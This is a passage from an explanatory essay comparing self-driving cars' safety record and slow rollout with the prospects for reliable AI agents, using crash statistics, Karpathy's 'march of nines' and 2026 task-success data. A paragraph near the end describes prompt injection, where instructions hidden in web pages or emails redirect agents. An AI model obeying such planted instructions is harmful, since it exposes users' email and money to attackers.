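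A more serious omission is dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. A Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without crashing adds nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The published comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if it contributed, say by making another driver swerve. Waymo has a sound reason for this exclusion, since the police records used for human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles. But because of these omissions, a low crash rate can't by itself show that regulators were wrong to keep the cars off freeways.

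### Deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. That confidence level requires a distance over which human driving would lead to about three deaths, and the American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

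Waymo passed that distance in about July 2026, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024. At least three have involved a driverless Waymo since then:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles stopped in traffic, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider.
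- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo, which had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

By these accounts, the Waymo car didn't start any of the three crashes. The deaths still count, because the human death rate also includes people who die in crashes that someone else caused. With three deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 710 million miles to pass the same test.

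Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it does publish a combined count of serious-injury and fatal crashes. Through June 2026 that count was about three in its five established areas, so at most about three crashes were fatal, apart from any for which Waymo couldn't get a police report.

The IIHS data provide a suitable benchmark. Off freeways, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it is much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

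Waymo has also tried to answer the question by simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating crashes that humans had can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

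## Self-driving cars as an analogy for AI agents

Some AI researchers expect AI agents to repeat the slow history of self-driving cars. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations many years before the public could rely on them.
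2. The delay was long because each further gain in reliability took years.
3. AI agents already give impressive demonstrations, and they face the same climb.
4. Dependable agents are therefore also years away.

The history of self-driving cars clearly supports the claim about early demonstrations. It mostly supports the claim about reliability, though cost, regulation and the fear of a crash also slowed the companies. People mainly disagree about whether AI agents will be as hard to make reliable.

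### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, compared AI agents to self-driving cars in an October 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He calls what followed a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each additional nine, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

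Karpathy thinks the same applies to software wherever mistakes do serious harm, as when a bug in a working product leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not to hobby projects, where a bug hardly matters. He also sets a high standard for agents, something like an employee or intern you could hire, and he expects that to take a decade. Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" one day earlier, and that he and Karpathy were using different definitions. Some of the disagreement about dates is therefore about what counts as an agent.

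The nines matter because errors accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

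Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. So if each nine takes the same amount of work, steady work makes the length of tasks an agent can handle grow exponentially, and progress is slow only if each nine takes a long time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Real agents can often run a test, see it fail and try again. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent redoes those steps, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, which raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. A check that good adds about one nine of reliability. Agents may not check their own work that well, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again when it checks, and may approve its mistake.

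Many failures can also happen at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in together that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Thousands of copies of one AI model could likewise run into trouble at the same time, with too few people to help them all.

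Driving also shows how much the number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. Human drivers have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles, and Waymo has one per 1.5 million. If each mile counts as a step, humans have more than five nines and Waymo has more than six. But Waymo's cars in California need remote help about once every 200 miles, so they have only two nines for driving a mile unaided.

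Karpathy similarly said of remote staff that the companies haven't really removed the driver but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He admitted that he didn't know the details at Waymo, where remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them. Still, his point partly undercuts his own argument. Waymo runs a useful service with two nines of unaided driving because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and request help. An agent that reliably stops and requests help would also need far fewer nines than one that always has to finish alone.

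### Whether the real world sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving beyond the last.

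Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to face a milder version of this limit. A mistake in booking travel is much less serious than a crash, but it is still too serious for an agent to learn by making thousands of them with real customers. Much of what an agent needs to know about a workplace is also unwritten, so agents have to do some of their learning separately inside each organization. Even a reliable product spreads slowly. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them.

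Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned this in a conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). One of her replies was that skills learned where practice is easy might transfer to settings where it is difficult. If a model practices on 10 million rounds of video games, it might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of 10 million.

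Her other reply was that agents may be unreliable because they lack one or two skills, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If models reached human level at that, they might become more reliable at many tasks at once, without anyone having to improve each one separately. In the arithmetic, self-correction adds a check to every step.

This is the best objection to the march of nines, and Narayanan partly accepted it. He thought a long delay was likely but "not logically required." Cotra asked how he would react if, by 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said that would significantly change his view.

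Brooks has tested his caution about self-driving cars by making dated predictions. In January 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked this prediction correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would have to grow from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong, and his conclusion seems right.

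Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's San Francisco service already looks much like the one he described, but Brooks has not conceded. He argues that the companies promised cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo relies on people who intervene remotely. His forecasting record is good evidence that the service spread slowly, but much weaker evidence about how soon one city could have it.

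### Where agents differ from cars

Coding agents' errors are the easiest to undo, because a programmer can throw away bad code before anyone uses it, while nobody can take back a collision. Mistakes in research can also be easy to undo. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

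Payments and medical decisions are more like driving. Money sent to a criminal may never be recovered, and a patient can't undo taking the wrong drug. Errors are also harder to catch beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor cite software from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

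Coding includes both kinds of job. Writing a repair is reversible, but installing it on a system that millions of people use may not be. Anthropic describes its model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to put the repair into use. This keeps a person involved at the one step where a mistake would be serious, and still saves most of the time.

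Agents can also spread faster than cars. Someone has to buy, charge and clean every additional robotaxi, while another copy of an agent needs only computing capacity. Patel raised this in the interview and Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." A coding agent also doesn't usually need approval city by city. Medical software often needs a regulator's approval, so medical agents may have to wait much as robotaxis did.

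Patel also suggested that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's AI models already have. Moving an agent into a new occupation might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still make many mistakes and nobody knows exactly how much general understanding they have.

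Feedback is much faster in coding than on the road. An agent can run a test suite in minutes, and developers can let it fail millions of times without hurting anyone. That makes coding closer to AlphaZero's chess than to driving. Feedback can be slower in finance and medicine, where fraud may take weeks to discover and a bad treatment may take months to show its effects.

Karpathy considers software engineering harder than driving in some respects because it covers many more situations. But that breadth also lets a company start with the jobs that agents do well, as Waymo started in Phoenix. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent can therefore have something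 like an operating domain, though its limits are harder to define than a geographic boundary.

Deliberate attack is the one respect in which agents are clearly worse off than self-driving cars. People have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, but they had to be there in person. Anyone can hide instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to read and follow, a trick known as prompt injection. An attacker who finds a version that works can repeat it against every copy of the agent. A failure rate of one in a million in ordinary use therefore offers little protection, because the attacker will deliberately repeat the case that fails. The danger is greatest for agents that can read a person's email and spend their money.

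### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best data on how fast agents are improving. It estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks assigned by its staff without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

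If agents fail at a constant rate per hour of work, both increases imply that the failure rate roughly halved in seven months. At that pace, each additional nine of reliability takes about two years. Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which is about the same pace. If it continues, agents would reach 90% on the two-to-four-hour tasks around the middle of 2028 and 99% about two years later.

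This projection gives the analogy some support, but it is only a rough guide. It rests on two months of figures from one company that sells agents. The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate, as The Rundown AI points out. AI progress could also speed up if agents do more of the research. Agents have no measure equivalent to injury crashes per million miles, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

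The same data cast doubt on the assumption that errors accumulate without being corrected. If they did, agents that succeed at 46% of tasks of a given length should succeed at about 21% of tasks twice as long. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate on the longer tasks. Either the agents are correcting some of their own errors, as Cotra hoped, or staff are choosing long tasks that happen to be easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) offers evidence that a good demonstration still overstates reliability. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

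Given several tries, those five models always got at least one right answer in a family. They were able to answer correctly but didn't do so every time, so retrying would help only if there were a way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The exam makes models look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The exam also tests single answers rather than long tasks, so it provides evidence that inconsistency persists but doesn't measure how often an agent's work fails.

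### Fast growth after a slow start

Self-driving cars also offer a more hopeful lesson for agents. Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly for about two years after its service opened to the public, then very quickly. Once a system is reliable enough for a particular use, its deployment can grow much faster than its reliability.

For agents, the threshold depends heavily on how long their work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes any failed attempt from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, though it still fails more than half the time. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the agent wastes time even at 46%. That is a good reason to expect agents to spread through coding well before they make medical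 decisions unsupervised.

Use of AI agents can rise suddenly, as it did within OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex, its coding agent, was 56 times higher among its researchers in June 2026 than in November 2025, and 13 times higher in its legal department, measured by how much text the agents produced. The amount of text is a poor guide to its value, and OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, but the figures do show that people with easy access to agents may not wait for near-perfect reliability before using them.

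The analogy's most basic weakness is that it relies on one technology, which people often choose because it was slow. The length of the delay is also unclear. It lasted anywhere from five to 19 years, depending on the starting and ending points, and Karpathy, who starts from a self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon in 1986, thinks it isn't over. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects may well arrive gradually but this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples run from a few hours for AlphaZero to nearly 40 years for electricity in factories, so the choice of comparison largely determines the forecast.
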